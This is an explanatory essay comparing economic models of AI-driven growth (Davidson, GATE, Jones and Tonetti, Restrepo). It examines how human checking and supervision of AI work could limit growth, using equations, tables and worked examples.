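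Adding difficult tasks to the end of the list cuts the computing power AI needs for its first 1% of tasks to about a thirtieth, and investors ramp up spending on AI roughly two and a half years sooner. In the online version of the model, takeoff lengthens from about 3.5 years to 8.6. It would last 11 years if the curve left the early tasks as hard as they were before.

#### Slower takeoff and later full automation

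Davidson concludes from the model that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff generally means that full automation comes sooner. This is because a wider gap makes AI useful earlier, which gives it more time to speed up research.

This holds if only the gap changes. But if takeoff is slow because AI's work needs a lot of human attention, AI's help with research would be worth less too, so ρ should fall as the gap widens. Davidson's lesson reverses, with slower takeoff and later full automation, if the gap widens from 10,000 to 10 million, the research ρ falls from −0.5 to −1.25, and the model no longer lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

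The reversal shows that the lesson depends on which settings change together, but not how much of the delay comes from ρ. Davidson found that, at the central settings, full automation comes about five years earlier if AI can make up for less training with more thinking. Removing that option could therefore account for much of the delay.

### How sensitive the forecast is to ρ and λ

Davidson also tested how much takeoff speed changes when one setting moves from its conservative to its aggressive value and the rest stay the same. Of the seven settings that mattered most, the computing power needed for full automation came first, the size of the gap second, and the parallelization exponent λ third. The strength of human bottlenecks in research, which ρ controls, came sixth.

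That ranking suggests ρ has a modest effect within the range Davidson considered plausible. But Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the test as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The reviewer who asked about delays also pointed out that one setting's effect can depend on the others, and wanted Davidson to vary the settings in pairs. For AI-created work, the most useful pair to vary would be ρ and the gap, since heavy supervision would affect both.

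The toy version of the loop gives a rough idea of the effect of ρ alone. If researchers have unlimited AI labour, lowering ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 makes takeoff almost twice as long. Lowering ρ from −0.5 to its lowest possible value makes takeoff only about three times as long, because the freed researchers still move to the remaining tasks. These figures probably overstate the effect in the full model, where AI labour is limited and research also needs equipment.

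The other setting that could represent AI-created work is λ, which covers duplication and coordination among researchers. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, part of a review of Davidson's report, reports the effect of lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1. Ten times as much research effort produces about five times as much progress when λ is 0.7, but only about 1.3 times as much when it is 0.1. Even so, full automation moves only from 2040 to 2045 at the central settings. The delay is two years with the aggressive settings and more than five years with the conservative ones.

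In the model, λ applies to human researchers as well as AI, so lowering it to 0.1 slows research even before AI can do much of it. Some of the five-year delay may therefore come before takeoff starts. The delay may seem small, since a λ of 0.1 implies far more waste than the λ of about two thirds that Davidson estimates, but it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty in coordinating AI or show how much longer takeoff itself would last.

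Davidson's way of estimating the returns to research also offsets part of the effect of λ. A lower λ means that past researchers wasted more of their effort, so each unit of useful effort must have produced more progress. The estimated returns rise to match, and the two changes cancel out as long as research effort keeps growing at its old rate. When effort starts growing faster, as it does after investors wake up, a lower λ delays the resulting progress. This reasoning assumes that past research involved the same waste. If coordinating AI agents wastes effort in new ways, past data on human research won't reflect that waste, and the estimated returns won't rise to offset it.

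## Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates how much the world ought to spend on AI, given what automation would earn. Davidson's model of 2023 instead assumes how fast that spending will grow. Both models link computing power to the share of tasks AI can do, and both use a fixed list of tasks.

### How investment becomes growth

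GATE has three modules. The first models how spending becomes effective compute. The money can go to chips, research on better chips, or research on better software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. Expanding quickly is expensive because factories take time to build. Each year, 30% of the chip stock wears out.

The second module turns effective compute into automated tasks:

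f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀), for C between C₀ and T

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, and C is the effective compute behind the best AI, including a bonus for letting it think longer. Below C₀, f stays at 10%, which represents the work computers already do. At T, AI can do every task, including physical ones. By default, T is 10^36.5 operations and C₀ is about 10^30.6. With the largest bonus for thinking longer, f starts to rise once the biggest training run is about 230 times as large as the biggest at the start of 2025. Each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks.

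In GATE, computing power that isn't used for training goes to running "digital workers". Matching one person's work for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The default simulation starts with 10^28 operations a year for this purpose, enough for more than a trillion digital workers on the tasks already automated. Most of these workers are closer to document-scanning software than to human employees, because the figure for the easiest task comes from 1990s character-recognition software.

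The third module calculates output. If Lᵢ people and Nᵢ digital workers do task i, the amount done is:

Xᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ for automated tasks

Xᵢ = Lᵢ for the rest

The usual formula combines the tasks into a total labour input, with ρ set to −0.65. Output depends on that total raised to the power 0.65 and on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, raised to the power 0.35.

A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker in charge of the whole world economy, makes the choices that connect the modules. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. The planner tries to maximize the benefit people get from consumption over time, discounting future benefits by 5% a year. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold. The model has no competing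 companies, prices or wages.

By default, *GATE* assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks. In the alternative setting they never move, which *GATE* describes as leaving the labour force for good. In the equation, however, they stay on their old tasks, where they add almost nothing once AI labour is plentiful.

### The default run and the actual economy

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reports growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year while automation is under way, or roughly 6% to 60%. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027.

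The actual economy has shown no sign of this. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 (Australian Industry Group, 2026), and in October 2026 it forecast 3.1% for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Potlogea and Ho, two of GATE's authors, had already called the 2027 figure "extremely unlikely" in a follow-up essay, *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). Benzell and Fradkin, economists who discussed the model on their podcast, put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand (*Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, 2025).

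The default run was wrong from its first year, 2025, when the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI, nearly a quarter of world output. The paper estimates that actual spending on computing power for AI was about $200 billion in 2024. Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation that early figures can differ from real ones because the model solves for the best possible investment. Ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026 is therefore evidence against the default run as a forecast, but it is only weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do 30% or 50% of all tasks.

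In Potlogea and Ho's results for that question, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

They also can't fully explain why investors spend so much less than the planner. The possible reasons they give include future regulation, the cost of robots, and AI companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their research. The need for people to check the AI's work could be another. The planner invests so heavily because full automation would replace labour that now earns about $50 trillion a year. Investors would expect a smaller return if they thought they would have to keep paying people to check the AI.

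### Human work that grows with AI

The paper's limitations section describes the list of tasks as "static and exogenous", meaning that nothing in the model can change it. It adds that a single constant, ρ, represents all the ways people and AI depend on each other, although these are likely to be more varied and change over time. GATE leaves out new tasks because they were hard to compute and because the model was not mainly about labour markets.

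This leaves no place for human work that increases with the number of digital workers. In GATE, the people doing all the tasks add up to the workforce, L. If each digital worker needed a fraction v of a person's time for checking and supervision, the limit would become:

(people doing tasks) + v × (digital workers) = L

With v at 0.1, the default workforce of 3.6 billion could check at most 36 billion digital workers, even if nobody did anything else. Once AI could do every task, labour input could grow only as fast as the workforce (0.25% a year by default) plus the rate at which v fell. If people halved the checking time every year, AI labour could still double every year. The forecast would then depend mainly on how quickly checking time falls, and GATE has no parameter for that.

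The table compares this missing requirement with settings GATE does have. It starts from the 10% of tasks that computers already do and gives the largest possible increase in labour input as AI takes over more, assuming AI labour is free. Output would rise by the same factor once ordinary capital had caught up. In the last column, people must spend six minutes checking each piece of newly automated work that would take a person an hour, and they divide their time to produce as much as possible.

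| Share of tasks automated | Workers move (default) | Workers move, ρ = −5 | Workers never move | Workers move but must check AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 70% | 16 times | 3.7 times | 5.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 260 times | 14 times | 29 times | 6.8 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | 10 times |

The paper estimates that training compute has recently been growing about 100,000-fold per decade. At that pace, once automation started to rise, AI would go from doing 10% of tasks to 40% in about four years. Even with no new capital, the default column implies average growth of about 18% a year over that period. With checking, growth would be about 10%, and with ρ at −5, about 8%. Checking could therefore nearly halve growth at this stage, but growth would still be far above normal.

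### Settings that could stand in for this work

#### Workers who never move

Early in automation, this setting is a good substitute because people who check AI all day add as little to the remaining tasks as people who have stopped working. Potlogea and Ho combined it with two other assumptions that slow growth. Companies spend less on research because they don't capture all its benefits, and investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

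If the rest of GATE is right, losing the freed workers would not be enough to keep growth near 3%. But this setting never limits how much AI labour the economy can use, so it understates the effect checking would have late in automation.

#### A lower ρ

GATE accepts values of ρ from −5 to −0.2. Potlogea and Ho found that even bottlenecks much stronger than the default usually did not prevent a large acceleration within the first five years. The table suggests that this is because freed workers still raise output in the remaining tasks, however low ρ is, as they do in Davidson's model.

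In the table, when AI can do 70% of tasks, a ρ of −5 gives almost the same result as checking does, but at 90% it gives twice the gain. Davidson's suggestion of lowering ρ to allow for new tasks has the same weakness. Users can't choose a still lower value because, according to the paper, the model's solution becomes unstable.

#### More computing power for full automation

Raising T treats the new work as something AI will learn to do later. In Davidson's model, adding hard tasks at the end of the list made the early ones easier. GATE avoids this by default because C₀ rises with T. With T at 10^41, the highest value the website allows, automation starts to rise only when the largest training run is about 24,000 times its size at the start of 2025, instead of 230 times.

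That delays growth less than one might expect. Benzell and Fradkin chose the most pessimistic settings they could and still got 10% growth in 2030. They also tried narrowing the range of computing power over which automation happens, from 55% to 40% of the distance between the largest existing training run and T. Automation then needed about 40 times as much computing power to start, but the surge in growth came only a year later, in 2028 instead of 2027, apparently because the planner's enormous early investment made up the difference.

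Epoch AI's documentation lists T and the width of this range among the parameters that matter most, along with the returns to research on chips and software, but it doesn't list ρ. But T can represent AI-created work only as a delay, which fits if AI will learn to check its own work but not if people will have to keep checking it.

#### Tasks that AI never does

Users can also cap the share of tasks AI will ever be able to do. With a cap of 80%, the other 20% could represent decisions that people insist on keeping, such as judging court cases. Labour input could still grow about 45-fold, because everyone would move to those tasks. The tasks reserved for people are a fixed part of the economy from 2025 onwards, however many AI agents the world runs.

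#### A resource that can't grow

GATE has an optional third input to production whose supply never increases, intended to represent land or natural resources. A user could instead use it to represent the limited attention of people who take responsibility for AI's work. With this input at its highest setting, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital raises output only 25-fold.

This comes closer to the missing requirement because the scarce input slows growth even after full automation. But in the formula, enough labour and capital can make up for any shortage of that input, so output can still grow without limit. Benzell and Fradkin suggested changing the formula so that other inputs could not easily replace the scarce one. The scarce input would then be a weak link, which is the subject of Jones and Tonetti's 2026 model.

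#### Research spending

GATE's research equations contain money rather than people or tasks, so the model could represent checking inside AI companies only as wasted spending. This would have little effect, because the default parallelization exponent is 0.14. If checking used up half the research budget, progress would at first be only 9% slower, and if it used up nine tenths, 28% slower.

That result depends on an exponent that the GATE paper calculates by multiplying an estimate of 0.4 for Stockfish, a chess program, by 0.35 to allow for research getting more expensive as spending rises. Chess programs are unusually easy to check, since a new version can play thousands of games against the old one without anyone watching. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about research in which people have to read the results and decide whether to trust them.

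### Reviews from both sides

Epoch AI asked outside experts to review the model and published a review by the economist Ben Golub. He recommended publication and praised the model for taking bottlenecks seriously, which many technology leaders do not. But he called the constant ρ "a significant limitation". An AI that now handles routine work for experienced professionals might later replace them or become their manager, so how people and AI depend on each other could change completely during the period the model covers. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold after such a change.

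Golub also asked the paper to discuss more fully how ignoring new tasks affects the most important predictions. The published paper concedes that new tasks might rule out full automation, as some commentators expect, but doesn't estimate how much they would change the results. It also acknowledges that one constant is too simple, citing the study by Ide and Talamàs that Golub recommended.

Benzell and Fradkin objected to using the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, since nobody knows how well one task, such as trimming a hedge, substitutes for another, such as pouring a latte. They advised users to choose a very low ρ, because a minority of tasks that are hard to replace can hold back the whole economy. They also wanted the model to allow for new tasks appearing faster than AI can automate the old ones, and for governments slowing AI down with safety checks.

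Their own podcast gave them an example of how automation can create work. Fradkin first described transcription as a solved task, then admitted that he still corrects the transcripts now and then. Without AI, the podcast would probably have no transcripts, so AI had created both the transcripts and a little human work correcting them. GATE would count only a transcription task that no longer needs people.

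The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE projected AI progress that was too slow, arguing that its assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", whether in speed or quality. Even the 95th-percentile scenario on GATE's website was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median forecast. If AI becomes much better than people at everything, it may also become better at checking work. In that case, adding a requirement for human time would make GATE less accurate.

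In their reply to critics, Potlogea and Ho noted that objections came from both directions, and worried that adding more bottlenecks to lower the model's growth might amount to forcing it to give the desired answer. That concern is fair for a parameter chosen only to bring growth down, but it applies less to checking time, which researchers can measure. Epoch AI's current documentation still describes a fixed range of tasks and lists a full sensitivity analysis as future work.

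### Research outside AI

GATE also leaves out discoveries AI might make in medicine, energy or manufacturing, which would speed up growth. In the model, AI improves chips and software, but the economy's general level of technology never changes. The authors say this omission might make their estimates too conservative. They left such research out partly because, under many settings, it would make growth accelerate without limit, and the planner's calculation would break down.

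Adding new tasks to the model could increase both human work and growth. Golub's example of a new task was taking part in medical trials of drugs developed by AI. If AI proposed ten times as many promising drugs, researchers would need many more volunteers and doctors to test them, and each trial would still have to last long enough to show whether the drug worked.

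## Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model of 2026

Slow drug trials are one example of a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around such links. They use it to estimate what automation has contributed to American growth since 1950, and then to simulate what AI might add. They leave out new tasks, explaining that an extra task can lower output in an economy where every task is essential.

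### Slow people and fast machines

Total output comes from the same kind of formula as in the other models, with σ at 0.3. That makes ρ about −2.3, so bottlenecks are much tighter than in Davidson's model (−0.5) or GATE (−0.65). Within each task, machines and people are interchangeable:

Yᵢ = mᵢ·Kᵢ + hᵢ·Lᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour used in task i, while mᵢ and hᵢ are how much of the task one unit of each completes. Firms use whichever is cheaper for the task. If r is the cost of a unit of capital and w is the wage, machines do the task when mᵢ/r is at least hᵢ/w. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 12 invoices an hour, at $2.50 each, while software costs $20 an hour and processes 10, at $2 each. The firm uses the software, even though the clerk is faster.

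A firm switches to machines when their cost falls to the level of people's, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person would have improved very little. Jones and Tonetti write this as:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

Productivity growth here means growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. The baseline covers people getting better at individual tasks, plus everything else that affects productivity. For American private business since 1950, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, where −0.1% is the baseline and the 3.6 points are a minimum estimate. The last term comes from machines improving faster than people, and it accounts for nearly all the growth. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because a graduate today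 with no computer would probably be little better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti base σ on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across whole industries. Those estimates include firms' freedom to automate more tasks, while σ describes a fixed division of tasks, so σ should be no higher than the estimates. The average estimate in one survey of the literature is 0.3, and estimates in recent studies range from 0.4 to 0.7.

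Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen. The fall is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't help much in determining whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6.

### What unlimited AI labour would add today

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of:

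(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would raise output by about 1% with σ at 0.3, or 2% with σ at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP. Making all cognitive labour infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% with σ at 0.3, or 50% with σ at 0.5.

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, also reports a gain of 19%, but with AI replacing half of all inputs instead of a third. The formula gives 19% in that case when σ is 0.2, which implies even tighter bottlenecks.

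The formula leaves out what freed workers could contribute. If the half of the workforce that AI freed moved to the remaining human tasks, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. The 19% figure fits an economy in which checking and supervising AI takes up all the time AI saves.

### Growth if automation had stopped in 1950

To estimate how far automation had spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and assess how much of each task machines did at different dates. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

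Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved at their actual pace but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Productivity growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower, an 87% reduction. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered. People would have kept doing the other two thirds almost as slowly as before.

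In sectors where the calculation stops automation in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% of productivity growth for computers to 57% for motor vehicles. These losses are smaller partly because they had less time to build up.

The 87% is sensitive to the assumptions. With σ at 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, more than all the growth that took place. If automation spread at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines' and people's improvement would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving very little of the evidence that this gap drove growth.

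The estimate has also changed between versions. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at essentially all productivity growth and called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

The method also excludes new tasks from the data. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that people or machines already did in 1950, so the list could not include programming a welding robot or securing a company network. Human checking may still count when it is part of an old task, because the instructions define automation as work "performed without human involvement" and allow for partly automated tasks.

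Leaving out new tasks makes automation look faster. If people had gained new tasks since 1950 equal to a tenth of the original list, and machines did none of them, the automated share in 2023 would be 74% instead of 81%, and the pace of automation would be 1.3% a year instead of 1.7%. That pace is about midway between 1.7% and half of 1.7%, the rate at which the gap nearly disappears.

### Two simulations

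Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their simulations. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of output funds more research. This feedback speeds up growth, but the tasks still done by people slow it down. They assume that people's own productivity at each task rises by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by judgement. They also set the parallelization exponent λ to 1, so research loses nothing to duplication or poor coordination, although ideas still get harder to find.

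The simulations differ mainly in how quickly machines improve:

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | infinite income around 2060 |
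| If people always keep 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to 0.5% | growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

If AI continues past patterns, income per person in the model is only 13% higher in 2060 than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. The path on which machines eventually do everything is indistinguishable for 75 years from the path on which people always keep some tasks, so it would be impossible to tell from growth figures in 2060 which path the economy was on.

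The computer-sector simulation begins with growth at more than twice the actual long-run rate of 2%, so its dates assume a sudden break with the past and don't predict when that break will come. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mix. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) presented newer results in which the fast simulation reaches 13% growth in 2040, while the slow simulation's results hardly changed.

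Jones and Tonetti also give a rough test for whether growth will explode when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / initial growth of output

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With initial output growth of 3%, including population growth, Φ is about 1 when AI continues past patterns and about 2 in the computer-sector simulation.

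The equations also show what would happen if AI gave people new work. Suppose people gained one new checking task for every four tasks they lost, and each new task counted as much as an ordinary one but added nothing to output by itself. The human part of the list would then shrink only three quarters as fast. In the slow simulation, this would initially cut annual growth from 2% to about 1.4%.

In the fast simulation, Φ would fall from about 2.1 to 1.6. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, which dates the explosion earlier than the full simulation does, would then put it about 40 years after the start instead of 23. These figures apply only to work beyond what earlier machines created, because the model already matches past growth, which happened while people were tending and repairing machines.

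### Why Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks

In a short passage headed "New tasks?", Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that repairing a computer and entering data into a spreadsheet are tasks that "did not always exist". If tasks could easily substitute for one another, adding new ones would raise output, as new products do in Paul Romer's growth model of 1990. Adding tasks would also raise output in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where each new task replaces an old one. But when every task is essential, Jones and Tonetti write, "adding new tasks could easily reduce output".

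Jones and Tonetti fix the number of tasks and require each one to be "something that has always been done". The method of doing a task, which they call a procedure, can change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Firms use whichever procedure is cheapest, so inventing a better one has the same effect in the equations as making machines or people more productive at the old task.

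Jones and Tonetti also tried adding a second layer to the model, in which inventors create new kinds of goods that require new tasks to produce. They found that this made the model much more complicated but left many of its predictions unchanged, and they suggest it for future research. That version would suit new products such as video games better than it would suit checking, which customers rarely buy for its own sake.

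### A worked example with checking

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how an added task can lower output. Let σ be 0.5, so that ρ is −1, and give the economy one unit of labour. With two equally important tasks, the formula becomes:

1/Y = 1/X₁ + 1/X₂

If people do both tasks, each task gets half a unit of labour, so 1/Y = 2 + 2 and output is 0.25. The table shows what happens when machines take over one task and someone then has to check their work.

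| Situation | Machine task | Remaining human task | Checking | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both tasks | none | 0.5 each | none | 0.25 |
| Machines do one | 100 | 1 | none | 0.99 |
| People must also check, with equal weight | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.249 |
| People must also check, with a tenth of the weight | 100 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Machines do that checking too | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |

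A checking task with the same weight as the other tasks cancels the whole gain from automation. If it has a tenth of that weight, it adds 0.1/X₃ to the right side of the equation, where X₃ is the amount of checking. Output is then highest when people spend 24% of their time checking, well over a tenth, because neglecting an essential task lowers output a lot. With σ at 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, they would spend a third of their time checking, and automation would raise output by 51%, compared with 169% without the checking.

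Work such as checking can cancel the benefit of AI but should not leave a firm worse off than before, because a firm free to choose would not use AI if checking cancelled the gain. Defence against other people's AI can leave a firm worse off, because the firm may need it even if it uses no AI. In the example, if people did both original tasks and had to do defence work with a tenth of the weight, output would fall from 0.25 to 0.19.

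The loss also depends on how the modeller sets the weights. The example keeps the old tasks' weights the same when it adds a new task. If the modeller instead scaled the weights to add up to 1, each old task would matter less, and automation would still raise output by half even with a checking task of equal weight. When the checking task has only a tenth of the weight, scaling hardly changes the result.

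The example leaves out the possibility that checking grows with AI use. If machines did a million units of their task instead of 100, the people in the fourth row would still spend 24% of their time checking. A weak link added this way is a better model of work that the economy always needs in about the same proportion, such as a fixed programme of audits, than of a queue of AI output that lengthens as machines produce more.

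### Whether checking is a new procedure

Some checking of robots' work fits Jones and Tonetti's approach well because the task existed before automation. In slides from February 2026, Jones lists "quality control" among the tasks a firm must get right, and car factories inspected cars long before robots built them.

A procedure in which AI drafts a contract and a lawyer reviews it is harder to fit into Jones and Tonetti's model, because each procedure in their equations uses either capital or labour, never both. But if the AI costs so little that only the lawyer's time matters, the combination works like an increase in human productivity. A lawyer who needs six minutes to check a contract that once took an hour to write is, in effect, ten times as productive.

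In the worked example, treating checking this way gives output of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 from adding a separate task with a tenth of the weight. But a separate task could lower output, while the new procedure never could, because firms would use it only if it was better than the old one.

The new procedure would also leave contract writing as a human task. Productivity in human tasks rises by only 0.5% a year in the simulations, and at that rate a tenfold improvement would take about 460 years. Neither simulation includes a sudden jump in people's productivity when they switch from doing tasks to checking them, so both may leave out a large early gain. After the jump, growth would depend on how quickly people got faster at checking.

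Another way to include checking is to treat it as an extra cost of using machines, which would delay automation. Suppose machines' productivity rises 3.6% a year relative to people's, and wages rise 2% a year relative to the cost of capital. If checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, firms switch to machines about two years later than they would without checking. If it takes half the time, they switch about 12 years later.

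Security and oversight are the hardest to describe as procedures, because stopping an attacker from hijacking a company's AI agents is not a new way to write contracts or answer customers. A modeller could count it under an old task such as guarding property, but the model's task weights are fixed, and that task's weight would have to rise as firms used more agents.

### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

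Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model contains little that is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, and each new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey instead expects firms to concentrate their research on bottleneck tasks, where it is most profitable.

The worked example supports Coey's point about the incentive. When people spend 24% of their time on checking, making machines ten times as productive at their existing task raises output by only 0.5%, while machines that could do the checking would raise it by 72%. Jones and Tonetti recognize that research "presumably shifts when tasks can be automated", but mention this only as a limitation of their calculation for 1950. Their simulations keep the single stock of ideas.

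The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives the critics some formal support. In it, machines improve as they gather data from the work they do. When tasks are complements, machines keep improving at the next tasks in line for automation and eventually do everything. A rule that reserved checking for people would interrupt this process, because machines would gather no data from checking.

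But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee quick success. In his slides from May, Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which took more than 20 years to develop after a robot race in 2005.

Coey suggests several other changes to the model:

- AI research could have its own feedback loop, separate from research in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have since built models of this kind. They estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.
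- Digital workers could be a third input alongside people and ordinary capital, with a supply that grows through investment in AI. This would relieve the shortage of human labour, unless each digital worker needed some of a person's time.
- People and machines could do bottleneck tasks together, so that better machines also made people more productive. A lawyer reviewing an AI's draft would fit this version much better than the current one.
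- AI could change the research process itself by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas will keep getting harder to find as they did in the past.

Coey admits that such changes are far easier to propose than to model. Coey was responding to the January draft, whose main results came from a single set of assumptions about the pace of automation. By the end of March, Jones and Tonetti had addressed part of the complaint that they only extrapolate from history by adding the computer-sector simulation.

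*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. The computer-sector simulation has the same property, so the models differ mainly in speed.

### Whether general AI would leave any weak links

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor made a broader objection in July 2026, after hearing Jones speak. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30%. Earlier machines each did a narrow job, so automation left a long tail of tasks that nobody had yet built a machine for. AI that can learn almost any task, combined with capable robots, could take over much of that tail at once. On this view, the value of σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour.

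Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, including calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and negotiating a delicate business deal. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that the economy needs to grow, and adds that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect recent progress.

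Much of this disagreement is about when tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti's equations produce explosive growth once machines can do every task, and the blogger expects that they would give the post's growth rates with earlier automation dates. The historical data can't show who is right about the timing, because they only show how quickly firms automated tasks with narrow machines. The blogger's forecast assumes that the trend in AI's test performance will extend to physical work, which goes well beyond the evidence.

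Jones partly agrees with the critics. Jones writes that faster growth requires machines to take over "the vast majority of the weak links", and considers it distinctly possible that they will. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Jones agreed that the weak links in the current model "are always humans" but said that land and natural resources could be weak links too. Jones saw no reason why growth could not become significantly faster within 25 years, but doubted that it would within three or five.

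Jones also suggests in a talk that machines may eventually be able to do everything, but that society might still decide that people must run companies, or that "the human has to check the AI decision" (San Francisco Fed transcript, *Chad Jones*, 2025). That check would then be the bottleneck, and the people who did it would still earn good money.

The path on which people always keep 3% of tasks comes closest to this possibility. Growth on that path eventually falls to 0.5% a year because people hardly improve at the tasks they keep. If AI helped human checkers get faster each year, as Coey's version with joint work would allow, growth could stay higher even if a person still approved every decision.

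## Two models of what happens if AI can do the new work too

Checking, supervising and defending AI are work, so an AI that could do all work could do these jobs too. This is the strongest reason to expect that AI-created work will not slow growth for long. Pascual Restrepo, who built the 2018 model of new tasks with Acemoglu, models what the economy would look like once AI could do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate how output and wages might change as AI approaches that point.

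### Why machines take over every essential task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every valuable kind of work, and that the world's computing power will keep growing without limit. The amount of a task that gets done is:

X = L + Q/α

L is the human labour used on the task, Q is the computing power used on it, and α is the computing power needed to match one person. Total output depends on the X of every task. Restrepo does not specify the exact formula but requires, among other things, that doubling every input doubles output.

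The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, making decisions and maintaining national security. Supplementary work is useful, but output can keep growing while its amount stays fixed and its value stays limited. Possible examples are hospitality, design and the work of judges. The constant-σ formula in the earlier models cannot represent supplementary work, because every task in it is a bottleneck.

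As computing power becomes abundant, the value of an extra unit falls towards a constant, A. If only people did some bottleneck task, the size of the population would limit how much of it got done, and the value of doing more would keep rising. Eventually that value would exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the task, and firms would start using machines for it. A very high α delays this but can't prevent it.

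Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, and if no supplementary work remains purely human, output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

H is all human labour, measured by the computing power that could replace it. People now add to what machines produce instead of limiting it, so output eventually grows as fast as computing power. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save. That value stops rising, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People who do supplementary work earn less than this value, since firms would otherwise replace them with computing power.

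Restrepo also lets AI do scientific research. Output growth then rises to 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing power grew by 30% a year and β were 3, output would grow by 40% a year. Growth would be fast but not explosive, because nothing in the model makes computing power grow faster.

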